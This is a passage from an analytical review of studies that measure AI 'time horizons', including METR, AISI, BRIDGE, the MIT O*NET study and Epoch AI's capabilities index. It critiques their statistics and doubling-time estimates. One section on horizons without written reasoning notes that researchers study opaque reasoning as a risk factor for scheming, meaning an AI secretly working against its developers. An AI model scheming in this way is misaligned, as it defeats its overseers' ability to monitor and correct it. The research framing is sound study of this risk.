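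It is less clear whether security horizons are growing as fast as METR's. AISI itself calculated the 4.2-month doubling time in the table, using METR's 80% horizons for the best models since OpenAI's o1-preview. Including Mythos Preview lowers it to four months. This is the fairest of the comparisons because the threshold and period match AISI's own, and it shows almost the same rate. METR's own figures for recent years differ by more than a month, so a difference of half a month means little. The Lyptus rate since 2024, however, is much slower than METR's.

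Differences in token budgets weaken even AISI's comparison. AISI capped its models' tokens at a level it knew was too low, whereas METR tries to give its models as many as they can use. With 50 million tokens, AISI's trend would be faster than the one it calculated from METR's data. The close match between the doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months may therefore be partly a coincidence, and security horizons may grow faster than software horizons when token limits don't hold models back.

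The levels are easier to reconcile. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons. If the same holds for AISI's tasks, Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 65 to 95 minutes. The Lyptus trend, with a similar token budget, gives a little under two hours at the time of Sonnet 4.5's release. For Opus 4.6, METR's estimate of 12 hours is almost four times the 3.2 hours in the Lyptus study. However, a fivefold token budget raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon by nearly as large a factor, and METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. That leaves little of the gap to attribute to security work being harder for AI. Only Peters's estimate of six minutes is still far from the others, and most of the human times behind it were guesses.

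## Inferring human times from AI results: the BRIDGE study

The security studies needed a human time for every task, and much of their disagreement came from guesses about those times. *BRIDGE*, posted in February 2026 by Fengyuan Liu, Jay Gala and colleagues at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, instead infers human times from AI results. Liu and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which models solved it, then converted that difficulty into human time using METR's timed tasks as the reference.

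BRIDGE found that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months and described this as an independent reproduction of METR's result. The reproduction is only partly independent, because both the conversion into human time and the results for most of the older models come from METR's data.

### From successes and failures to minutes

Liu and colleagues combined public results with their own test runs on five benchmarks and recorded each outcome as a success or a failure.

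| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Known human times | AI models that also attempted METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1 | 170 | At least half of a model's runs succeed | Measured or estimated for every task | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | The fix passes the tests | Four time bands | 6 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | 38 contests, three goals each | Official scoring | None | 0 |
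| GDPval (office work from 44 occupations) | – | An AI judge gives at least 4 out of 5 | None used | 0 |
| CyBench (security puzzles) | Puzzles that at least one model solved | The correct flag | First-solve times | 1 |

The models range from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. More than 100 other entries are coding agents from the SWE-bench leaderboard that attempted none of the other benchmarks. About half of all possible model-task pairs have a result.

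The next step fits an IRT model of the same form as Moss's:

logit *p* = *a*ᵢ·(αⱼ − θᵢ)

As before, αⱼ is the model's ability, θᵢ is the task's latent difficulty, and *a*ᵢ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50% whatever the discrimination. If *a*ᵢ is zero, strong and weak models are equally likely to succeed, so the task provides no information about ability. Moss built human time into the difficulty, but this fit uses no human times.

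Models that attempted more than one benchmark let the fit place the benchmarks on a common scale. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an even chance of solving certain METR tasks and certain SWE-bench issues, the fit gives those tasks and issues the same difficulty. MLE-bench and GDPval have no models in common with METR's data, so the fit links them to METR's tasks through SWE-bench.

Liu and colleagues then fitted a straight line to METR's tasks, for which they had human times:

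log₂(*t*) = *s*·θ + constant

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, so *s* is log₂ 2.26, or about 1.18. The line explained 81% of the variation in log time. If METR's tasks were spread evenly over 13 doublings, the typical error for a single task would still be a factor of about three. Like the link between human time and average success, the fit may depend heavily on the contrast between SWAA's tasks, which take a few seconds, and all the others.

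Suppose a difficulty of 0 corresponds to 10 minutes (an invented value). A task with a difficulty of 2 should then take a person 10 × 2.26², or 51 minutes. A model with an ability of 3 has a 50% horizon of 10 × 2.26³, or 115 minutes.

The 80% horizon also depends on discrimination. An 80% chance of success requires log-odds of 1.39, so the task's difficulty must be 1.39/*a* below the model's ability. The same model's 80% horizon is 87 minutes with METR's average discrimination of 3.92 and 41 minutes with GDPval's average of 1.10.

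### Predicted and actual human times

On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose from each time band to the next, and the medians were roughly the right size. Two simpler methods did worse. The first used only the share of models that solved an issue. It underestimated the times because it didn't account for many of the agents being much stronger than the older models in METR's data. For the second, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions, but their estimates for the longer bands were too similar to tell those bands apart.

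It is less clear whose working time the predictions represent. The SWE-bench annotators imagined an engineer who already knew something about the code, but the conversion to human time is based on METR's baseliners, who were new to their tasks. Predicted times were most often between 4 and 15 minutes. When METR's contractors fixed four issues from the shortest time band, they took 33 minutes on average. If those four are typical, SWE-bench issues are easier for AI than METR tasks of the same length, and the predictions are too short for someone new to the code.

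On CyBench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the first-solve time. The benchmark has only 40 puzzles, so 92.3% must be 12 of 13, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39. The predictions had an R² of only 0.45. Both figures can be true if a few predictions were far off, or if the solved puzzles had taken people similar amounts of time. In the second case, guessing the same time for every puzzle would have been accurate to within a factor of two for about 80% of them.

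The CyBench result is still some evidence against Peters's finding that security horizons were a tenth of METR's. If security puzzles were ten times harder for AI than METR tasks of the same recorded length, the predicted times should have been far too long, and they were not. But Liu and colleagues excluded the puzzles that no model solved, which are the most likely to show such a gap. Also, only one model, GPT-4o, attempted both CyBench and METR's tasks.

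Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 consistently overestimated the CyBench times. This supports the suspicion in *WeirdML Time Horizons* that its AI-estimated times were too long, though WeirdML uses a different kind of task.

The remaining two benchmarks provide little validation. On MLE-bench, predicted times ranged from less than a minute to several hours for a valid entry and were mostly 4 to 64 hours for a medal. This order is reassuring but unsurprising, because an agent can't win a medal without a valid entry. For GDPval, the most common prediction was again 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for assignments that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed to reflect their real work. Lenient grading may be partly responsible, because it makes tasks look easier and so shortens the predicted human times. A score of 4 meant that the work was "close to meeting the requirements,"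 and the AI judge had no expert answers for comparison.

### Six months per doubling

To measure the trend, Liu and colleagues took the model with the highest estimated ability in each two-month period and converted its ability into a 50% horizon. The horizon doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours by late 2025. The best 80% horizon was about 40 minutes. The paper's text also gives a six-month doubling time for the 80% horizon, but a figure caption gives seven months.

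METR's TH1 trend from 2019 to November 2025 has a doubling time of 6.4 months, which is close to the BRIDGE estimate. The BRIDGE estimate offers less support for the faster growth METR found since 2023, with doubling times of 5.4 months on TH1 and 4.3 months on TH1.1. Liu and colleagues calculated their uncertainty bands by resampling the leading models, so the bands don't include any error in the conversion factor of 2.26.

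The horizon lengths agree less well. *BRIDGE* ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first, and its two-hour figure for the 50% horizon is less than half the 4 hours 49 minutes METR gave that model, though still just inside METR's confidence interval. At 80%, *BRIDGE* gives the longer horizon, about 40 minutes compared with METR's TH1 estimate of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5.

The reversal probably arises because METR's success curve includes tasks that are unusually hard for their recorded length, while *BRIDGE* predicts each task's length from its difficulty. Tasks of equal predicted length are therefore equally difficult, which makes failures on short tasks rarer and lengthens the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is a third of the 50% horizon in *BRIDGE* and about an eleventh in METR's results for Opus 4.5.

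The rule for scoring METR's repeated runs has a similar effect. If a model has a 65% chance of solving a task in each of eight independent runs, it has an 89% chance of solving it in at least four, which counts as a success in the fit.

The 80% results also rank OpenAI's o3 unexpectedly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more with tasks a model can barely do than with achieving high reliability. Their formula can't show this because it gives each model a single ability, which means a model that is behind at 80% must also be behind at 50%. A more likely reason is that the two models were tested on different tasks. The data include no o3 runs on METR's tasks, and Liu and colleagues ran o3 themselves on other benchmarks with a simple scaffold.

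### How much of the agreement is built in

On their project page, Liu and colleagues say they reproduced METR's result without human completion time annotations. Their plain-language summary for ICML, the conference where they presented the work, is more precise and mentions "a small set of tasks with known human completion times." Those times are essential to the doubling time. If ability grows by *g* units a year, the horizon doubles every

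1/(*s*·*g*) years

The AI results determine *g*, and METR's human times determine *s*. A doubling time of six months implies that *g* is about 1.7. If each additional unit of difficulty had corresponded to 1.5 times as much human time, instead of 2.26 times, the same AI results would have given a doubling time of 12 months.

The method therefore can't detect a systematic error in METR's human times. Under the *k* and *c* rule described earlier, such an error distorts the doubling time in *BRIDGE* by the same proportion as it distorts METR's.

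Much of the agreement for older models also results from reusing METR's data. *BRIDGE* has no other benchmark results for eight of the 14 AI models with METR results, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1. It therefore estimates their abilities almost entirely from METR's runs, and it uses METR's human times to convert those abilities into time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian later found that abilities estimated from METR's runs match METR's horizons almost perfectly once rescaled. For these eight models, *BRIDGE* is a reanalysis of METR's data, so a large disagreement about their growth would have been surprising.

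The results could have differed in three ways. Difficulty could have been only weakly related to human time, as it was for questions about videos. The predicted times for SWE-bench and CyBench could have been far from the recorded ones. Ability could have grown much faster or more slowly across the models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model with METR results in these data, than it had before. The other benchmarks provide new evidence about the growth rate for those later models.

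That evidence covers only about nine months, and the top model, Opus 4.5, has results only on SWE-bench Verified. Most issues in that benchmark have a predicted length of less than an hour, so few of them help determine whether the model's horizon is two hours or five. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which also uses IRT but treats whole benchmarks as test items, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first instead.

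The newer models may have improved more slowly by *BRIDGE*'s measure than by METR's. METR's horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 2.3 doublings in nine months. *BRIDGE* gives no figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but if that model's horizon was also about an hour by its measure, the rise to two hours is one doubling.

Connecting benchmarks in this way also assumes that a gain in ability raises success on all of them. If SWE-bench is easier than METR's tasks for every model, the estimated difficulties account for that. But if companies trained newer models especially heavily on problems like those in SWE-bench, their scores would overstate their progress on METR's tasks.

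### The direction of the regression

Some of the disagreement about the level may come from how Liu and colleagues fitted the line. They predicted human time from difficulty, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's general method for capability anchoring predicts difficulty from human time.

The two lines differ whenever the fit is imperfect, because a regression pulls its predictions toward the average. The line that predicts time from difficulty gives somewhat shorter times for hard tasks, and somewhat longer times for easy ones, than the reverse line, which predicts difficulty from time. On the same axes, the ratio of their slopes equals R². With an R² of 0.81, each unit of difficulty would multiply human time by 2.7 on the reverse line instead of 2.26, and the doubling time would fall from six months to 0.81 × 6, or about 4.9 months.

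Using the reverse line would also change the estimated horizons. If METR's tasks have a geometric mean length of about five minutes, a two-hour horizon on the original line would become roughly four hours on the reverse line, which would remove most of the gap with METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

Predicting time from difficulty is reasonable for estimating how long a particular task takes. For a time horizon, predicting difficulty from time is closer to METR's definition, which is based on how often a model solves tasks of a given length.

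### If the relation is not a straight line

Part of Liu and colleagues' argument for the straight line is circular because it relies on the trend they want to test. They argue that if AI capability grows exponentially, as earlier work suggests, ability on the IRT scale rises steadily, so difficulty should be linear in log human time. But the line doesn't depend on this argument, because it can be checked directly against METR's timed tasks. The high R² shows that a line fits well overall, though it doesn't rule out bends.

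Nguyen and Fithian found such a bend in METR's data, where difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. This is a more serious problem for *BRIDGE* than for METR, which already has a human time for each task. If a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task are equally difficult for AI, no formula can recover their lengths from difficulty alone. A method that had to assign both the same time might assign about eight minutes, the geometric mean, and be wrong by a factor of about four for each. Predicted times for SWE-bench and GDPval cluster around eight minutes. The flat region may be the cause, but many of the tasks could also really be that short.

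If the line bends for longer tasks, the estimated growth rate will be wrong. Suppose that above one hour, each unit of difficulty tripled the human time instead of multiplying it by 2.26. At the same growth in ability, the horizon would then double every 4.5 months, but the straight line would still give a doubling time of six months. Predictions of up to 64 hours extend beyond METR's longest tasks, so there are no timed tasks to support the line at those lengths.

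Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to IRT scales in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. The logistic curve determines which gains in score count as equal gains in ability, and other curves can fit benchmark results just as well. Anchoring the scale to human time could in principle solve this, but only if the conversion can stretch or compress different parts of the scale, which a straight line can't do.

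### Follow-up work

Researchers have so far built on the linear relation more than they have tested it. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the relation without retesting it, but its results are relevant to two of the method's weaknesses.

One is that *BRIDGE* treats every combination of a model and a scaffold as a separate test-taker. *Agent Psychometrics* instead adds an ability for the model to an ability for the scaffold:

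logit *p* = α(model) + α(scaffold) − θᵢ

This connects leaderboards that share models but few exact combinations. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested it on combinations missing from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The predictions scored 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Fits to all the results scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher. Applying the same split to *BRIDGE* could show whether o3's low position comes from the model or from its scaffold.

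The other weakness is that someone still has to run many AI models on each new benchmark. One agent's run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. *Agent Psychometrics* predicts difficulty from the task itself, including the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and the reference solution. For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the combined predictions had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.84.

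For entirely new benchmarks, the best scores were 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and 0.74 on GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs faster. Fits that used the actual results scored 0.91 on both. Combining these predictions with the line from *BRIDGE* would give estimates of human times without timing people or running AI models, but errors in predicted difficulty would add to the roughly threefold error in converting difficulty to time.

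## Tasks and conditions where the rate or the method did not carry over

METR's method and the inferred times in *BRIDGE* both depend on longer tasks being clearly harder for AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that this is barely true for ordinary text-based work. In that study, the time horizon doubles every 2.7 months, although success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Ward and colleagues measured a much longer doubling time of 373 days when models could not write out their reasoning. Neither result shows that METR got its own rate wrong.

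### Workers as judges

Mertens and colleagues, most of them at MIT's FutureTech research group, took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 selected 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones where AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples, each a scenario of about 150 words with all the necessary information. The published results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, from nearly every kind of occupation.

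The study tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, from small open models to GPT-5. Five models answered each example in no more than 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation, who did not know that AI had written the answers, then rated all five from 1 to 9 on how a manager would see the work. A 7 meant that the answer was good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

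The same people estimated how long the task would take, nearly always after reading the answers. Their median estimate was 2 hours 45 minutes. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because of failed attention checks, implausible times or repetitive ratings. Of the roughly 60,800 remaining ratings, 60% were at least 7, 50% were at least 8, and 27% were 9.

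These conditions differ from METR's in almost every respect: each model gave a single written answer, people scored it, and nobody timed the tasks.

### How slow progress can produce a short doubling time

On the O\*NET tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of a usable answer by only 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by about 0.08, compared with about 0.6 on METR's tasks. The odds of success therefore fall by about 8% per doubling on the O\*NET tasks and by about 45% on METR's.

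To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues kept only the leading models of each quarter and added a trend over time:

logit *p* = 0.438 − 0.308·log₁₀(*t*) + 0.411·*y*

Here *t* is the human time in minutes and *y* is the model's release date in years since January 2023. Doubling *t* adds 0.301 to log₁₀(*t*), so the slope per doubling, β, is 0.308 × 0.301 = 0.093. The yearly gain, γ, is 0.411. The doubling time is therefore β/γ = 0.093/0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months, by the earlier identity. That identity requires older and newer models to have the same slope, and their slopes were nearly the same.

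The table compares this with METR's trends, assuming a slope of 0.6 for METR's tasks. The last row is hypothetical and combines progress on the O\*NET tasks with METR's steeper slope.

| Tasks | Slope (β) | Yearly gain in log-odds (γ) | Doubling time | Success rate a year later on tasks that start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET tasks | 0.093 | 0.41 | 2.7 months | 69% |
| TH1, since 2019 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 7 months | 81% |
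| TH1.1, since 2023 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 4.3 months | 89% |
| O\*NET gain with METR's slope | 0.6 | 0.41 | 17.5 months | 69% |

Measured in log-odds of success, models improved on the O\*NET tasks at about a quarter of the rate implied by METR's trend since 2023. The horizon still doubled faster than METR's because success declines with task length less than a sixth as steeply. Mertens and colleagues themselves note that if the curve is almost flat, a tiny upward shift that automates virtually nothing new can produce an extremely short doubling time.

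The horizons themselves are hard to interpret. The formula gives the best models of August 2025 a 50% horizon of roughly 1,300 hours, far longer than nearly all the tasks in the study, and an 80% horizon of less than three minutes, shorter than nearly all of them. An error of 0.1 log-odds, or between two and three percentage points of success, would more than double either figure or cut it by more than half. With METR's slope, the same error would change a horizon by 12%.

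Stricter standards make the problem more obvious. The doubling time is 2.4 months for answers that match an average worker's and 1.6 months for answers that are better. Yet the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve at the strictest standard, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for merely usable answers. Models therefore appear to be improving fastest at superior work when measured by doubling time, but slowest when measured by failure rate.

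In about half of the 22 groups of occupations, success didn't clearly fall with task length. For legal work, estimated success rose slightly with length, though the uncertainty was large. A time horizon has no sensible value there, because success never falls to 50% as tasks get longer. METR would not have reported a horizon for the O\*NET tasks as a whole either, because the slope relating success to length is far below its minimum of 0.25. Human time has very low predictiveness on these tasks, in Nguyen and Fithian's terms.

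### Why the curve is flat

Subject matter alone can't explain the difference in slope. Computer and mathematical occupations, the group closest to METR's tasks, had a slope of only 0.29 per tenfold increase in task length, almost the same as the overall figure. METR's short tasks don't explain it either. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got a slope of 1.08, which fell only to 0.99 when they dropped the shortest tasks. (A slope of 1.08 is about 0.33 per doubling, roughly half METR's usual figure, probably because this fit pools models of very different ability.) Fitting each model separately also left nearly all the O\*NET curves flat.

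Errors in the workers' time estimates are a more plausible explanation for the flatter slope than Mertens and colleagues conclude. They started from METR's slope, added random errors to the workers' estimates, and checked how large the errors had to be to flatten the slope to 0.27. The median error would have to be a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausible.

But that simulation treats the workers' original estimates as exact. If those estimates already contain errors, the true lengths vary less than the estimates do, and smaller errors are enough to flatten the slope fourfold. Errors would have to account for three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the estimated times. The middle 80% of the estimates runs from half an hour to 25 hours, so if the errors are random and roughly normally distributed on the log scale, the median error would only need to be a factor of about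 2.4.

Errors that large are possible. METR found that 80% of its own estimates were within about a factor of four of the true length, which implies a median error of about a factor of two. If the workers' estimates were equally noisy, the true slope on the O\*NET tasks would be about twice as steep, and the doubling time would be about five months instead of 2.7. Five months is close to METR's figures for recent years. But the slope would still be below 0.2 per doubling, so the horizon would remain a poor measure.

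Long O\*NET tasks may also be long in a different way. Like Ord, Mertens and colleagues suggest thinking of a task as a chain of dependent steps that one serious error can ruin. The number of such steps is

*N* = *N*₀·*t*^*d*

where *N*₀ is a constant and *d* determines how quickly the chain grows with human time. If *d* is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps. The slope of the success curve is proportional to *d*. If METR's tasks had a *d* of 1 and everything else were equal, the fourfold difference in slopes would put *d* at 0.25 for the O\*NET tasks. A task ten times as long would then have only 1.8 times as many dependent steps.

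METR selects against tasks that can be trivially split up, because it wants each task to be a coherent unit. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But a worker who has to write many similar product descriptions would reasonably report a long task, even though no description depends on the one before.

The study's format probably removed other difficulties. A 20-hour job may involve finding information, working through files and talking to colleagues, but here the model was given the facts in the scenario and wrote a page or two. Workers may have included the missing activities in their time estimates. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks exclude work with files and repeated contact with other people. They note that the 700-word limit should have hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper, and that 84% of the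 answers were under 600 words. These points address the word limit but not the work left out of the tasks.

Workers could also have missed errors that would show up only when someone tried to use the answer, and such errors may be more common on long tasks. But human judgment can also be stricter than a test. METR reports that the agents it tested did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

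The "rising tides" of the title are broad, gradual improvements, while "crashing waves" are sudden jumps in which AI masters a narrow group of tasks. The flat curve is good evidence that tasks of a given length don't all become feasible at once, but weaker evidence about any single task. If models always succeed on 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, the average can rise slowly while each task switches abruptly from failure to success. Mertens and colleagues collected only one answer per model for each example, so their data can't show how often this happens.

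### A similar pattern in real use

Anthropic (2026) found that success rates fell fairly slowly as tasks got longer in a sample of Claude use from November 2025. Claude estimated how long the tasks would take a human and judged from the transcripts whether it had succeeded. For requests that businesses sent through the API, Anthropic's interface for other software, the success rate was about 60% for tasks of under an hour and 45% for tasks of five hours or more. If typical tasks in those groups take half an hour and six hours, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.17 with each doubling of task length.

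The fitted line for API requests fell to 50% success at 3.5 hours. The line for conversations in the Claude app fell more slowly and, when extrapolated, would reach 50% at about 19 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before, was about two hours. In a conversation, the user can divide the work into steps and correct mistakes, so the 19 hours partly reflects the user's contribution.

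Users also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, success rates look too high, especially for long tasks. Anthropic adds that a better model might not raise the curve, because users may give it harder versions of the same tasks. Usage data of this kind therefore can't provide a doubling time to compare with METR's.

### Forecasting success rates instead

Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a fixed task length. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect models to produce usable answers to most of the tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, depending on task length. The forecast is 85–96% for average-quality work and 78–91% for superior work.

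An April 2026 version of the study forecast success rates of 80–95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). The formula from the July version gives about 85–93% for the start of 2029, so the later data changed the forecast only slightly.

This forecast avoids the main weakness of the time horizon, because a small error in the success rate stays small. It still depends on the logistic curve, which determines how quickly the last failures disappear. An alternative curve gave similar results, but Mertens and colleagues warn that others might not. They also describe the forecast as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow. That holds only if progress doesn't accelerate, which the trend can't rule out because it covers little more than a year and includes no models released after August 2025.

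### Horizons without written reasoning

Ward and colleagues changed how the models could work rather than who judged them, by having them answer without written reasoning. Safety researchers study this ability because people can read what a model writes down but can't easily follow what it works out internally. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt calls such opaque reasoning a key risk factor for scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers' intentions. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

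Ward and colleagues report that the time horizon for models working without written reasoning doubles every 373 days, compared with every 182 days on METR's tasks. Over a year, that is roughly a twofold increase rather than a fourfold one.

The difference is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the slower rate runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's figure. Two checks make it more convincing. When Ward and colleagues analyzed subject areas separately, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, all longer than METR's. Leaving out the AI-estimated human times barely changed the result. Both checks rely on the same few models as the main result, so neither is independent of it.

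An earlier experiment provides some independent support. In December 2025, ryan_greenblatt applied METR's method to easy math problems that models had to answer immediately. The horizon doubled every nine months, or about 274 days, which is within the range Ward and colleagues found across subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Its horizon was about 80 times as long on METR's tasks, where it could reason and use tools. An AI model also supplied the human times, so errors in them could have affected both the horizons and their doubling time.

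The gap may arise because banning written reasoning shortens the horizons of new models much more than those of old ones. GPT-2 could make little use of written reasoning or tools, so removing them would barely affect it. Ward and colleagues put the best horizon at about three minutes. Going back seven years at one doubling every 373 days gives about 1.5 seconds, close to the two seconds that METR measured for GPT-2. The two trends seem to start at about the same place and separate as models learn to reason in writing and use software.

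The two sets of tasks are not comparable, so the difference between the rates is not a reliable measure of how much models gain from working beyond an immediate answer. If the tasks were comparable, the rates would imply about one doubling a year from better immediate answers and another from everything else METR's setup allows, including written reasoning, tools, and the chance to notice and correct mistakes. But many of METR's tasks require a model to run code and react to the results, so no model could complete them in a single answer. Success may also fall more steeply with task length on one set than on the other. If it fell twice as steeply on the benchmark questions, the horizon would take twice as long to double for the same yearly gain in log-odds.

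The question format alone probably doesn't explain the slower trend. METR found doubling times of two to six months on math and science questions when models could reason in writing, all shorter than the 246 days for the fastest subject in Ward and colleagues' study. Some of the difference could come from the choice of years, because METR's benchmark results are mostly from recent years, when progress was faster, while the 373-day trend goes back to 2019.

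When Ward and colleagues also included agentic tasks, which a model completes through a series of actions, the doubling time fell from 373 to 319 days. A model can keep intermediate results in the commands and files it writes, so acting in steps may partly make up for the missing reasoning. But the new tasks also changed the mix of subjects and lengths, and the confidence interval is too wide to show that the two doubling times differ. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to compare the same models on the same tasks, with and without reasoning, over the same years.

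## Epoch AI's comparison with its capabilities index

Epoch AI compared METR's time horizons with its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. METR's tasks were not among those benchmarks when the ECI launched, so the index can help check whether AI progress really sped up when METR's horizons began growing faster. Epoch AI has not replicated METR's measurement. Its page *METR Time Horizons* charts the horizons that METR calculated, so any error by METR would appear there unchanged.

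### One score from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. To compare models that may never have taken the same test, the method uses item-response theory, as *BRIDGE* does, but it treats each whole benchmark as one test item:

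logit *s* = *a*ᵢ·(αⱼ − θᵢ)

Here *s* is the expected score of model *j* on benchmark *i*. The ability αⱼ, difficulty θᵢ and discrimination *a*ᵢ work as they do in *BRIDGE*. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model and benchmark pairs. The fit uses neither release dates nor human times.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

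This is why the ECI can't confirm a doubling time. If the best score rises by *g* points a year and each point adds *v* doublings to the time horizon, the doubling time is 1/(*v*·*g*) years. As in *BRIDGE*, the benchmark scores determine only *g*, and *v* has to come from METR's data. If *g* rises from *g*₁ to *g*₂ while *v* stays the same, the doubling time shrinks by a factor of *g*₂/*g*₁, which doesn't depend on *v*. The ECI can therefore be used to check how much progress sped up, and when, without human task times.

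Ho and colleagues estimated *v* by fitting a line to the abilities and log horizons of about 60% of METR's models, then tested it on the rest. The line predicted the horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Combined with the growth in ability, it implies that horizons double about every four months, or every 3.4 to 5.0 months over the 95% confidence interval for that growth. (The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.) METR's estimate of 4.3 months since 2023 is within that range, but the agreement is weak evidence because the line was fitted to METR's horizons.

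Single benchmarks usually predicted METR's horizons less well than the index did. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. This is a reason for caution about *BRIDGE*, whose top-ranked model had results only on SWE-bench Verified.

### Faster progress since 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores of the best models. The lines met in April 2024, and the second was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just short of their threshold of 2. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly found one 38% of the time on average.

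Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data up to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that had set a new record on release, tried 5,000 dates for a bend in the trend, and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. Epoch AI describes the change as a 90% acceleration in its summary. When it resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80–90% of the samples, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Epoch AI also applied the method to METR's horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

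| Measure | Change in trend | Growth before | Growth after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' ability scale | April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 times |
| ECI, data to December 2025 | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 times (1.3–3.1) |
| METR's horizons | October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 times |
| ECI, data to September 2026 | First reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | About 2.2 times |

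The ECI and METR's time horizons both show progress speeding up, but the dates match less closely. Epoch AI's 90% interval for when the ECI's growth sped up runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes the October 2024 date for METR's horizons.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. Two factors may have moved the estimate earlier. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, so the top score hardly rose until spring 2024. The analysis also required its two fitted lines to meet, so if scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, the fit could only represent the jump as a bend some months before.

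In April 2026, Epoch AI published a better test that allowed for a jump. Epoch compared eight growth curves on the ECI, METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted each curve to earlier models and measured how well the curve predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. Moss's comparison had not checked predictions against later models in this way.

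Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the first three measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, which is consistent with its time horizons only weakly supporting METR's faster rate since 2024. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which give a model five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

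Epoch AI's latest analysis uses scores from September 1, 2026. The line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the other line. At the ECI's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double every 10 months if scores rose 6 points a year, and every 4.3 months if they rose 14 points a year.

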